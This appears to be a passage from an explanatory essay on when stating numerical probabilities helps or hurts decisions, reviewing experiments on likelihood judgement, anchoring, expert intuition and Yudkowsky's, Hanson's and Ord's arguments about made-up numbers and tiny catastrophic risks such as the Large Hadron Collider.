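Asking people for an estimate can also remind them of something they had overlooked. Rottenstreich and Kivetz, in *On Decision Making without Likelihood Judgment*, argue that people often choose without considering how likely anything is. They asked 396 students whether they would pay $2 to join a loyalty scheme at local sandwich shops. Members would earn one or two free sandwiches after buying either ten or twenty. Some students estimated their chance of buying that many before deciding whether to join, and others estimated it afterwards. The table shows how many chose to join.

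| Purchases needed | Reward | Joined, if they estimated first | Joined, if they decided first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One sandwich | 58% | 54% |
| 10 | Two sandwiches | 79% | 57% |
| 20 | One sandwich | 42% | 34% |
| 20 | Two sandwiches | 46% | 60% |

On average, the students gave themselves a 79% chance of buying ten sandwiches and a 44% chance of buying twenty. The offer of a second free sandwich is therefore worth more to someone who needs to buy only ten. Among students who estimated their chances before deciding, the larger reward made more difference when they had to buy ten. Among those who decided first, it made a difference only when they had to buy twenty. Rottenstreich and Kivetz think this second group was following a rule of fairness that a lot of effort deserves a large reward.

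The estimators' choices weren't perfect either. When they had to buy twenty sandwiches, doubling the reward raised the share who joined by only 4 percentage points. Rottenstreich and Kivetz attribute this to people seeing little point in a bigger prize they are unlikely to win, but 44% isn't a remote chance, and doubling the reward doubles its expected value at any probability. The small response to the reward looks like the same neglect of payoffs that Erev and Wallsten found.

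A second experiment by Rottenstreich and Kivetz separated thinking about a probability from stating one. They asked history students and business students how much they would bid for a company that was developing a device to control robots. The company would be worth $225 million if the device reached the market and $10 million if it didn't. Some students read that the company had built a working prototype, and others that it was still trying to build one. Half the students also read a reminder that they had to form their own view of the company's chances, but they didn't have to write down a number before bidding.

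Without the reminder, history students bid an average of $72 million if there was a prototype and $71 million if there wasn't. With the reminder, they bid $78 million and $57 million. The reminder made little difference to the business students, who already bid much more when there was a prototype.

When the researchers later asked for the company's chance of success, the history students put it at 57% with a prototype and 35% without one. By those figures, the company was worth about $133 million on average with a prototype and $85 million without. The students who had bid the same in both cases had therefore ignored what was, by their own group's estimates, a difference of nearly $50 million. They had put effort into the task, since they wrote longer explanations of their bids than anybody else. One student reasoned that a buyer who paid $75 million could spend millions on marketing and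 still make a large profit, which is true only if the device works.

The reminder worked without a number, so at least some of the benefit of asking "How likely is it?" comes from the question itself. This may also explain why estimating helped in one set of experiments and hurt in the other. In the video game, people could already judge the chances by eye and take them into account, so an estimate added little information and distracted them from the payoffs. The history students were ignoring the company's chances altogether, so drawing attention to those chances helped. The experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but it suggests a sensible rule for the couple: they should consider whichever they have been neglecting, the cost of the flat or how likely the builder is to be late.

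### Predicting another player

Economists often ask players in games what they expect an opponent to do. They worry that the question also changes how people play, and tests of this have had mixed results. *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs* (Rutström and Wilcox, 2008) lists four sets of researchers who found that asking about beliefs changed play and three who found no significant effect.

In their own experiment, pairs of students played the same game 36 times. One player chose up or down while the other chose left or right. The first player won $3.80 if the choices were up and left, 20 cents if they were down and right, and nothing otherwise. The second player won 20 cents whenever the first won nothing. Up is the better choice for the first player if the chance of left is above 5%. But the second player can see that up is tempting, and so has a reason to choose right.

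Some first players had to state the probability that their opponent would choose left before each round, and received up to 10 cents for accuracy. This changed how they played. The second players, whose possible winnings were equal, played much the same whether or not they stated probabilities. In Rutström and Wilcox's 2009 version, the effect occurred only in the early rounds, and simply guessing the opponent's next move didn't produce it.

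The researchers suspect that a large prize attracts people emotionally, and that stating a probability makes them think harder about their opponent. When emotion and careful thought lead to the same choice, asking for a probability doesn't change it. This may explain some of the conflicting results. It also means that drawing attention away from a big payoff can help if the payoff was getting more attention than it deserved.

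The same experiment casts doubt on how well people can report their own beliefs. Rutström and Wilcox also estimated each player's beliefs from the opponent's earlier moves, and these estimates could predict the player's next move better than the player's stated probabilities. The researchers suggest that people may not have direct access to the beliefs that guide their actions. A player inclined to choose "up" may have to infer from that inclination what she believes about her opponent, and she can get it wrong.

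Gächter and Renner (2010), in *The effects of (incentivized) belief elicitation in public goods experiments*, found that paying people for accurate beliefs can matter more than asking for the beliefs. They put 204 students in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student had 20 tokens and chose how many to give to a common pool. Each token given returned 0.4 to every member of the group, so it cost the giver 0.6 but made the group 0.6 richer overall.

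Some students also estimated how much the others would give on average. They were estimating an amount rather than a probability, but being asked could still have changed their choices. Asking without payment had no detectable effect on what they gave. When the researchers paid for accurate estimates, the estimates improved, but the students also gave more, especially in the last five rounds. An earlier experiment by the economist Rachel Croson, with a similar design, found that paid estimates made people give less. Gächter and Renner can't say for certain why the results differ. Their payments may have risen more steeply than Croson's with small improvements in accuracy, which could have encouraged the students to make one another's behaviour easier to predict.

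The same could happen outside a laboratory. If the builder's foreman earns a bonus for accurately forecasting the finishing date, he has a reason to make his forecast come true by speeding up or slowing down the work.

### Whether a number makes advice look rigorous

People may trust a guess more because they receive it as a percentage, a danger that worried the National Intelligence Council. Friedman and colleagues call this concern the "illusions of rigor" argument.

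In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan. He told President Obama that this offered "the best prospect for success", but didn't say how good that prospect was. The best available plan may still not be worth carrying out, so Obama needed to know how much the soldiers would improve the chance of success. Friedman and colleagues ask what would have happened if McChrystal had put the chance of success at 35%. The number might have made the plan look well researched, or drawn attention to a 65% chance of failure.

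Giving decision makers a percentage could do harm in three ways if it makes a judgement look more rigorous than it is. First, they might become readier to take risks. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to bet on a known probability than on a vague one, a tendency called ambiguity aversion, and a percentage may make a vague probability look known. Second, decision makers might give too much weight to the analysts' opinion, so that a good plan looks better and a bad one worse. Third, they might see no need to wait for more information.

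To test these predictions, Friedman and colleagues wrote three fictional cases: a raid to rescue hostages in Syria, a drone strike, and a plan to support local forces against insurgents. Each case had pessimistic, neutral and optimistic versions, with the probabilities given in either words or percentages. The 208 War College officials and another 1,458 people online rated their support for each action on a seven-point scale, and said how strongly they favoured waiting for more information. A further 199 people at Air University, another military college, judged only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

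The table shows how average support changed when people received percentages instead of words.

| | Pessimistic | Neutral | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| War College officials | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.04 |
| Online respondents | −0.39 | −0.75 | −0.16 |

None of the War College averages differs from zero by more than chance could explain, but they don't suggest that numbers encouraged risky action. Numbers clearly reduced support online, and they also reduced it at Air University, from 5.33 to 4.52. The results don't fit the second prediction either, because numbers lowered support most for the plans in the middle and didn't make the good plans more popular.

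The third prediction also failed, because people who received numbers were more willing to wait. At Air University, average support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. People given numbers felt at least as confident in their decisions as people given words, so confusion doesn't seem to be the reason.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a percentage by itself makes people reckless. But everybody who read the hostage case learned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, so readers who saw "65 percent" had just been warned not to take it for a measurement. A bare percentage in a headline, or one from a complicated computer model, might impress people more.

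### Whether the cautious choice was better

Numbers may have reduced support for the rescue simply because they described a worse plan than the words did. In the neutral version, the hostages were "likely" to be in the compound, and if they were there, special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive. The other version put these chances at 65% and 80%, which multiply to a 52% chance of rescuing the hostages. Two encouraging phrases may hide that the plan had close to an even chance of success, particularly since people find it hard to combine probabilities expressed in words.

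People may also have understood the words differently from the researchers. Mosteller and Youtz found that "likely" means 69% on average and "very likely" 85%, which would make the chance of a rescue about 59%. The difference is larger for the danger to civilians, because the researchers replaced "unlikely" with 35% but people ordinarily take it to mean about 16%. Anyone who read the words in their everyday sense was considering a safer mission and had good reason to support it more. If so, the experiment partly shows that vague words can make a risk look smaller than the writer intended, as "a fair chance" did before the Bay of Pigs.

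None of the three cases had a right answer, so we can't tell from the experiment who decided better. Friedman and colleagues note that other researchers think national security officials take too many risks, which would make extra caution an improvement on average. They also say that acting on incomplete information is sometimes correct.

Whether to wait depends on what waiting would achieve. Suppose that raiding an empty compound would almost certainly lead the captors to kill the hostages, but that a week of surveillance would show for certain whether the hostages were there. If they were, the raid could go ahead with the same 80% chance of success. If they weren't, the forces would call off the raid and have, say, an even chance of rescuing them later. The overall chance of a rescue would then be 0.65 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.5, or 69.5%, compared with 52% for raiding now. But if there is more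 than about a 25% chance that the hostages will die or disappear during the week, the forces should go now. An official who becomes more willing to wait on seeing "65%", without considering that danger, could make the worse choice.

There is less evidence on choices that researchers can score, apart from Erev and Cohen's finding that words and numbers served decision makers equally well. In Erev and Wallsten's video game, even the true probabilities drew people's attention away from the payoffs, so a correct number does not ensure a good decision. An adviser on a risky plan should state the stakes as prominently as the probability and explain the disadvantages of waiting.

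### Anchoring on a published number

People who hear a probability may keep their own estimates close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. Those who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates, although the number had nothing to do with the answer. If the couple tell their friend "60%" before he has thought about the builder, he may end up near 60%, even if they made the figure up and he would have said 30% on his own.

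The friend should move towards the couple's figure if they know more about the builder than he does. Anchoring is a mistake only when a number moves people further than the evidence behind it justifies. A listener can't always tell how far the evidence justifies moving, which is a good reason for the couple to say where they got their 60%.

Avoiding numbers wouldn't remove the problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* cites evidence that people's first impressions anchor their later judgements, and that careful analysis may not fully undo the effect. Words can create these impressions too. If the couple say the builder is "very reliable", that may influence their friend as much as a number would, and he will find it harder to notice how much his judgement has changed.

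Anchoring could also stop the couple from changing their minds. After telling everybody 60%, they may be reluctant to lower it when the electrician doesn't appear. But by their own earlier figures they should then say 33%, so if they say 50%, they or their friend can see that they haven't moved far enough. If they had said "probably", nobody could work out how much to expect them to change.

Numbers also make small changes easier to express. Friedman and colleagues cite research from the Good Judgment Project in which the most effective forecasters updated often and in small steps, for instance from 10% to 12%. Someone who described the first probability as "very unlikely" would have to describe the second the same way.

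The friend can protect himself by writing down his own estimate before he asks for theirs. If he writes 30% and they say 60%, he can infer from the difference that one of them knows something the other doesn't, or that at least one of them is guessing. If he hears their number first, he may never find out that he would have disagreed.

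## When trained intuition does better than a stated number

Before the friend can write down 30%, he has to turn a feeling about the builder into a number, and the number may be worse than the feeling. Yudkowsky makes this case in *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, using the example of catching a ball. A fielder who tried to work out the chance of the ball landing in each part of the field, and then which muscles to move, would probably drop it. She does better to leave the job to her brain's built-in methods. The argument runs roughly as follows:

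1. The laws of probability determine how far evidence should move a belief, but the calculation is often too hard for people.
2. The brain has other ways of coping with uncertainty, which use neither words nor numbers.
3. On some tasks these work better than deliberate reasoning, so the number a person reports may be less accurate than the feeling behind it.
4. Accuracy matters more than consistency, so people shouldn't make up numbers just to obey the rules of probability.
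5. A number with no numerical basis therefore adds authority without accuracy, and somebody who has only a feeling should usually rely on the feeling.

Yudkowsky thinks the laws of probability still apply to the fielder. Suppose she can choose between winning $10,000 if the ball lands in a certain square of the field and winning $10,000 if a die comes up six. If she prefers the bet on the ball for each of seven separate squares, she is treating each square as more likely than 1 in 6, so the chances add up to more than 100%. A bookmaker could exploit that inconsistency, though it may not stop her from catching the ball.

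The advice also doesn't rule out every rough number. Yudkowsky's rule is that "numbers should come from numbers", and he thinks almost any numerical basis is better than a vague feeling. The couple may say 60% if they got it from the builder's last ten jobs, but not if they only searched their feelings for a figure. He grants that putting feelings into numbers can expose the conjunction fallacy and other inconsistencies, though it may not show how to fix them. He even makes up a number, a 75% chance that his opponents would have argued the same way whatever physicists had published. One reader had assumed Yudkowsky was surer than that and found the figure useful.

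Some evidence supports the third premise. Players in Rutström and Wilcox's game seemed to act on beliefs they couldn't report accurately, though this doesn't show that the unreported beliefs were closer to the truth.

The fifth premise is harder to accept as a general rule. The Canadian intelligence analysts chose their numbers by judgement, and their forecasts were still very accurate. A feeling is also little use to anyone but the person who has it. The friend can't act on the couple's feeling about the builder, and even the couple can't weigh it against £1,500 in rent without some idea of how strong it is.

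### A fielder's rule without probabilities

Another reader questioned whether the fielder deals in probabilities at all. She can catch the ball without predicting where it will land, by moving so that she always sees it in the same direction. Suppose the ball is 20 metres above her hands and 20 metres away horizontally, so that she looks up at 45 degrees. If she keeps it at 45 degrees, it will be 10 metres away when it has fallen to 10 metres, and it will reach her hands when it has fallen the other 10.

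The reader added that no calculation from her first glimpse of the ball could replace this rule. She can't see the ball's path accurately enough, and even perfectly calculated probabilities would be useless if the likely landing area were bigger than her hand. Fielders who have to turn and sprint still look back at the ball before they catch it.

This supports Yudkowsky's view that the fielder shouldn't calculate, but it makes her a weaker example of a feeling of uncertainty working better than a number. The rule works because she keeps getting new information and can easily correct her mistakes. The couple have to decide in March and can't correct a mistake so easily in June. If they persuaded the landlord to accept two weeks' notice, their problem would be more like the fielder's, and they wouldn't need as accurate a forecast.

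### Making up a number and revising it

The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with much of the essay. He replied that most reasoning about social matters doesn't start from numbers, so Yudkowsky's rule would stop him from using numbers for most of what he thinks about. He advised people to make up a number and then revise it at the slightest sign that it doesn't fit their other numbers. He thought having to pick numbers was a powerful discipline for finding errors, and that the main danger was anchoring on the first one.

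One reader objected that if anchoring is so hard to overcome, people should avoid making up a number. Another answered that numbers may make anchoring worse but also make it easier to see. Hanson's method needs something to check the number against. The couple could discover that 60% for "on time" and 55% for "late" add up to more than 100%, but stating a single number doesn't correct a person's reasoning if they never check the outcome.

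In another reply, a reader argued that when a claim depends on several things being true, it is better to guess the probability of each part and multiply than to guess the probability of the whole, much as Alexander does in his defence of made-up statistics. People have gut feelings about the parts and the whole, but the brain is bad at multiplying, so the feeling about the whole is unlikely to match the product. The experiments on splitting questions showed, however, that guessing the parts helps only when people know more about them than about the whole.

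One commenter described updating made-up numbers with Bayes' theorem and concluding that something their intuition had completely ruled out would probably happen. The commenter said it then did happen. This is weak evidence, because the commenter wouldn't give details and people are more likely to tell such stories when the calculation turns out right. Neither side of the exchange could tell in advance when to trust intuition.

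### Two conditions for trusting intuition

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgements go wrong, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had spent much of his studying experts whose intuitions were impressive. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they found that they agreed on most of the issues. They adopted the economist Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory.

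This kind of recognition can be reliable only under two conditions:

- **Regular cues.** The situation must contain signs that have a stable relationship to what happens next.
- **Practice with feedback.** The person must have had long practice, with results that came quickly and were clear.

Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses.

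The best-known example is Klein's account of a fire lieutenant he interviewed, which Michael Aird quotes in *Potential downsides of using explicit probabilities* (2020). The lieutenant's crew was fighting what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire when he became so uneasy that he ordered everybody out. The living room floor collapsed as they were leaving. The fire was in a basement directly beneath them that they hadn't known about. The lieutenant thought he had extrasensory perception. When questioned, he recalled that the room had been hotter and quieter than he expected. The floor had been muffling the noise of the fire.

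Aird imagines a firefighter who calculates the risk instead of relying on intuition. He rates the heat at 0.6 and the flimsiness of the building at 0.5, multiplies them, and puts the chance of a collapse at 0.3. The calculation takes only seconds, but it leaves out the quiet, because he doesn't know that the quiet matters. His unease reflects the quiet, so he would lose knowledge by trusting the calculation over that feeling.

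The story shows that the lieutenant noticed real signs of danger, but not how often his unease was justified, because people rarely tell stories about floors that held. He may not have needed to be right often. If leaving a safe building is a fiftieth as bad as staying in one that collapses, he should leave whenever the chance of a collapse is above about 2%. A feeling that was right only one time in ten would still be worth acting on, but he would be badly overconfident if he stated it as a 90% chance of collapse.

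### Where the conditions fail

Long-range political prediction meets neither condition. In a study published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-range political forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is close to impossible. They imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how. Feedback is also poor, because it comes years later and is often ambiguous. Forecasting political events a few months ahead is less hopeless, as the Good Judgment Project's volunteers showed.

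People can learn the wrong lesson from experience, even when they have plenty of practice and quick, clear results. In the early twentieth century, a doctor seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease he predicted.

A profession may meet the conditions for some of its tasks and not for others. Weather forecasters are better at predicting temperature and rain than hail. The psychologist James Shanteau's 1992 review of the evidence on professional expertise listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions that did well and among those that did badly. He also listed intelligence analysts among those that did badly, yet the Canadian analysts did well two decades later, at least on forecasts whose subjects they could largely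 choose. Knowing whether someone has practised a particular kind of judgement and seen the results is therefore more informative than knowing whether they are an expert.

People can't tell whether an intuition is skilled by how confident they feel. In the 1950s Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would perform. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, but he remained just as confident in the next one. So the couple can't decide whether to trust their feeling about the builder by how strong it is. If they have hired only one or two builders before, they haven't had the practice that skilled intuition requires, however honest he seems.

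### Why numbers and intuition often fail together

These conditions create a difficulty for Yudkowsky's advice, because someone who has no numerical basis for a judgement may have no basis for trusting intuition either. People need regular cues and quick feedback to learn good probabilities, just as they do to train intuition. Weather forecasters and expert bridge players, for example, had both. In long-range politics, numbers have little evidence to support them, but intuition has no better source of information. Aird points out that intuition has its greatest advantage where trustworthy probabilities exist, because the expert has learned the patterns without learning to put figures on them.

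A fire commander can learn the signs of a weak floor from a limited number of fires and from colleagues' stories. To learn whether floors he gives a 30% chance of collapse do collapse 30% of the time, he would need to record many such judgements and their outcomes, including for buildings he left. He may well develop a useful sense of danger long before he can estimate its probability accurately.

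When cues predict an outcome only weakly, a formula often does better than a person. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no real difference in the other 65. The rules were often wrong too, but they used weak cues consistently.

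A formula can outperform an expert just by applying the expert's own way of judging without the variation from one case to the next. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the 11 scales of a personality test. He built a formula for each clinician from the weight that clinician gave each scale. When both judged new cases, the formulas almost always beat the clinicians they were based on.

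This result suggests a compromise between Yudkowsky and his critics. The clinicians had useful knowledge, and a numerical procedure made better use of it than they did. But Goldberg calculated his weights from numerical data on hundreds of cases, so his results don't show that a clinician would have made better judgments by stating a probability such as "70%".

### Describing jams and faces

Putting a judgement into words might itself make it less accurate, whether or not the person uses a formula afterwards. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, tested this with 49 students who rated five strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. The second group's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with those of trained tasters (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship), compared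 with 0.11 for the group that gave reasons for liking or disliking the jams.

A possible explanation is that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student may write about a jam's chunkiness because it is easy to describe, and then give it more weight than she did when she tasted the jam. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Those who analysed their reasons, or who rated every feature of every course, agreed less with expert opinion than those who did neither.

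In The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks point out weaknesses in the jam study. Most students gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have forgotten or confused the flavours. In an early version, five students wrote about each jam straight after tasting it and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to prove anything. The students may also have adjusted their ratings to match the reasons they had just written.

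Disagreeing with experts about jam may not be a mistake, either. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that people who change their attitude after giving reasons aren't necessarily worse off, since the new attitude might be better informed. But they suspect the change is often for the worse, because people usually form satisfactory preferences on their own.

Nobody seems to have published a large direct replication of the jam study, but researchers have repeated a related experiment on faces. In 1990 Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Those who then wrote a description of the robber were 25% worse at picking him out of a line-up than those who listed American states and their capitals. In *Registered replication report*, Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues (2014) repeated the experiment in 31 laboratories, where people spent five minutes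 describing the robber or listing countries and capitals.

The replication tested two timings, the first by accident. The organisers had reversed two of the tasks, so people described the robber straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes before seeing the line-up. Describing him made them only 4% less likely to identify him. After one laboratory noticed the error, 22 laboratories ran the experiment in the intended order, with the crossword before the description. This time, describing him made people 16% less likely to identify him. The harm is real but smaller than in the original study, and it depends heavily on when people give the description.

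People perceive flavours and faces, like the flying ball, much better than they can describe them. Estimating a builder's chance of finishing on time is a different kind of task, and nobody in these experiments stated a probability. The results give the couple some reason not to trust a list of pros and cons over a strong impression of the builder's character, but much less reason to avoid stating a probability such as 60%.

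They also don't show that people should leave decisions to the unconscious mind. In one early experiment, 60% of people chose the best of four cars after being distracted by solving anagrams, compared with 25% of those who had thought about the choice. But those who thought about it had to rely on their memory of 40 facts shown in random order. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, The MIT Press Reader reports, about 60% chose the best option whether they had been distracted or had thought about the choice.

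### Time, missing knowledge and other costs

Even a good number may not be worth the effort. Aird says he could spend hours modelling every relevant feature of headphones before choosing a pair, but that reading a few reviews and following his instincts would serve him nearly as well. The charity evaluator GiveWell spends hundreds of hours a year on such models, which makes sense because they direct tens of millions of dollars and GiveWell can reuse them. Yet Aird notes that the numbers for headphones would probably be more trustworthy than many of GiveWell's, so the reliability of a calculation's numbers doesn't settle whether it is worth the time. The couple's calculation about the flat is worth doing because it takes five minutes and could save them hundreds of pounds.

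Calculation can also make people neglect whatever is hard to quantify. Aird imagines a donor choosing between a charity that gives cash to very poor people and one that campaigns for laws to prevent suicides by pesticide. The effects of cash are easier to measure, so a donor who insists on numbers may never consider the campaign. The donor could instead make a rough estimate for the campaign, as GiveWell did. Leaving something out because its number would be uncertain is a mistake, since it amounts to treating it as zero.

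Aird lists several other possible drawbacks: overconfidence, too little interest in further information, anchoring, damage to a person's reputation, and the "optimizer's curse". The last arises because people choose the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is likely to be too high. Suppose ten builders each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, and the couple's estimates are typically off by 10 points in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 75% on average, but the builder they choose will still have only a 60% chance of finishing on time.

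Most of these problems apply to feelings as well. If the couple chose the builder who gave them the best impression, they would probably be disappointed in the same way. Aird thinks numbers could increase overconfidence but could also reduce it, because people can show their doubt with a wide range and calculate the value of more information. In experiments by Friedman and colleagues, percentages made people more willing to wait, which is some evidence against the fear that numbers make people stop looking.

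Either stating a probability or leaving it out can hurt a writer's reputation. Some scientists distrust a precise probability for something nobody can measure, while people used to calculation may think an argument without numbers is vague. This is a reason to be careful about publishing a number, but not to avoid using one in private.

### The Bayesian mindset

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, gives a broader defence of made-up numbers in *Bayesian Mindset*. He describes the habit of writing down probabilities and values and using them to make decisions. For example, if there is a 1% chance that he will use travel insurance that pays $500, the insurance is worth about $5 to him, so he shouldn't buy it for $10. He doesn't recommend this for most decisions, but thinks it is most useful for important ones where the usual rules of thumb don't help and one measure captures most of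 what matters.

Karnofsky values putting probabilities on beliefs partly because it separates disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Two politicians may argue over a spending bill without making clear whether they expect different results or care about different people. If each had to give a probability that the bill would lower future wages, and say how much that would matter, listeners could tell which it was and check the predictions later. He says practising with probabilities has also made him slower to dismiss possibilities that other people take seriously.

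Karnofsky's doubts are close to Yudkowsky's. People who put numbers on their beliefs may ignore knowledge they can't express as a prediction. A manager might distrust a plan to give one employee two bosses because successful organisations rarely work like that, without being able to say what will go wrong. Karnofsky also warns about "modesty probabilities", where people who think something is almost impossible give it a 1% or 10% chance to avoid seeming too sure, and so misreport how sure they feel. He describes the whole approach as an early experiment with little evidence to support it.

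*Bayesian Mindset* also says that some people do a lot of good by being overconfident, so the mindset is wrong for them. A reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that if overconfidence does good, Bayesian habits should endorse it. That may be right in theory, but people would need a fairly accurate view of the odds to know when overconfidence would help, and it is hard to be overconfident while holding that view.

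The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* accepts much of this but raises a more basic problem, which is that people need a reasonable picture of the possibilities before it is worth putting numbers on them. A poker player who knows the rules and the cards in the deck can usefully estimate what an opponent is holding. Someone at the table who has never heard of a card game could also assign probabilities to whatever he thinks might be going on and choose the action with the best expected result, but he would do much better to ask what the rules are.

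Copying one habit of an ideal reasoner, such as having exact probabilities, may not help a person reason better. The usual argument for it is that ideal reasoners have probabilities for everything and people should be as much like them as they can, but The Violet Hour argues that it is unclear what that would involve. An ideal reasoner considers every hypothesis, however strange, but a person who tried to would get nothing done. In economics, the theory of the second best shows that when one condition for an ideal outcome can't be met, meeting the others may make things worse, so anyone who recommends exact probabilities has to show that they help in practice.

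Researchers have shown that numerical probabilities can help tournament forecasters, who know what each question means and see the results. The evidence is much thinner for people who barely understand the situation. But people don't always need to understand a situation fully before they use numbers, since trying to estimate something can show them what they still need to find out. If the couple can't say how likely the builder is to be late because they don't know what work remains, they should ask him for a list of the jobs before they settle on a figure.

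## Very small probabilities and events without precedent

In 2008, physicists near Geneva were about to switch on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine that makes protons collide at higher energies than any earlier experiment. Some people feared that the collisions would create a black hole that could swallow the Earth. Nobody could estimate the probability of this from the record of earlier colliders, because none had reached those energies.

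In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky's main example of numbers that people shouldn't invent is an estimate of the chance that a particle collider would destroy the world. Physicists had published papers arguing that the collider was safe. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks replied that there was at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that their theory, model or calculations were wrong, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the collider would destroy the world if they were. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least 1 in a million.

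### When a safety argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the reasoning in a general form. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the argument's being sound. The rule of total probability, which the couple used for the windows, gives the overall chance:

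P(X) = P(A) × P(X given A) + P(not A) × P(X given not A)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe given in a report is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion to the total probability, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second case.

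A more reassuring report would hardly change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a 2008 safety paper on black holes, once spoke of odds below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with that figure would lower the total by only about 0.1%. The possibility of error matters much less for more common risks. If the report's figure had been 10%, the same two guesses would change it to 9.99%.

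Some evidence supports the first guess, the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong 1% to 2% of the time, even though they have every reason to be careful. The argument in an influential safety paper on an earlier American collider had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error.

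The second guess, the chance of disaster if the papers are wrong, has much less support. Ord and colleagues say few people would dispute that we have very little idea what it should be. A flaw in a safety case doesn't necessarily mean danger, as the American collider shows. Its safety case relied partly on the fact that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. In 2005 Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people couldn't have observed anything else, since they can only live on planets that have survived. By then the collider had been running for five years on a flawed argument. When they corrected the flaw, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

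With 6.5 billion people alive in 2008, a 1 in a million chance of killing everybody amounts to 6,500 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the experiment. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure, and asked for more analysis before the machine was switched on.

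### Yudkowsky's three objections

Yudkowsky would have accepted the argument if the speaker had said only that the papers might be wrong and that nobody knew what would happen then. He objected to the numbers, first because they made shaky reasoning seem authoritative. That is a fair criticism of the guess about what happens if the papers are wrong, but less so of the guess about how likely errors are. Retractions and dosing mistakes give that second guess at least a rough numerical basis, which Yudkowsky himself prefers to a vague feeling.

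He also thought that a calculation about one machine led people to overlook the consequences of applying the same rule elsewhere. People could make the speaker's argument against any new physics experiment, so he proposed debating whether to ban every experiment whose safety isn't certain. People would then remember more of the relevant history and of what they would lose under a ban. Ord and colleagues reply that their method doesn't prohibit everything. Dropping a pencil might end the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. This doesn't help with colliders, where people can describe how the experiment might cause harm but not how cancelling it would. Still, a number can make a general rule easier to debate. If physicists ran 1,000 experiments with a 1 in a million risk each, the chance of destroying the world would be about 0.1%, which many people would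 find too high.

Yudkowsky's last objection was that the numbers created an illusion that another physics paper could change the decision. No paper can remove the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so the speaker could always repeat the argument. Ord and colleagues agree that the doubt never disappears, but they point out that independent arguments reduce it. Mangano's paper, written with Steven Giddings, offered three:

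- Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would quickly evaporate.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays.
- If they neither evaporated nor kept a charge, cosmic rays would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see, except where the black holes grew too slowly to threaten the Earth.

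If each argument had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in a million. The failures aren't fully independent, because one misunderstanding of gravity could undermine more than one argument. But Yudkowsky is right to distrust the number from a speaker who would have said "1 in 1,000" whether there was one argument or three, because that speaker isn't using the formula properly.

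### A lottery that could destroy the world

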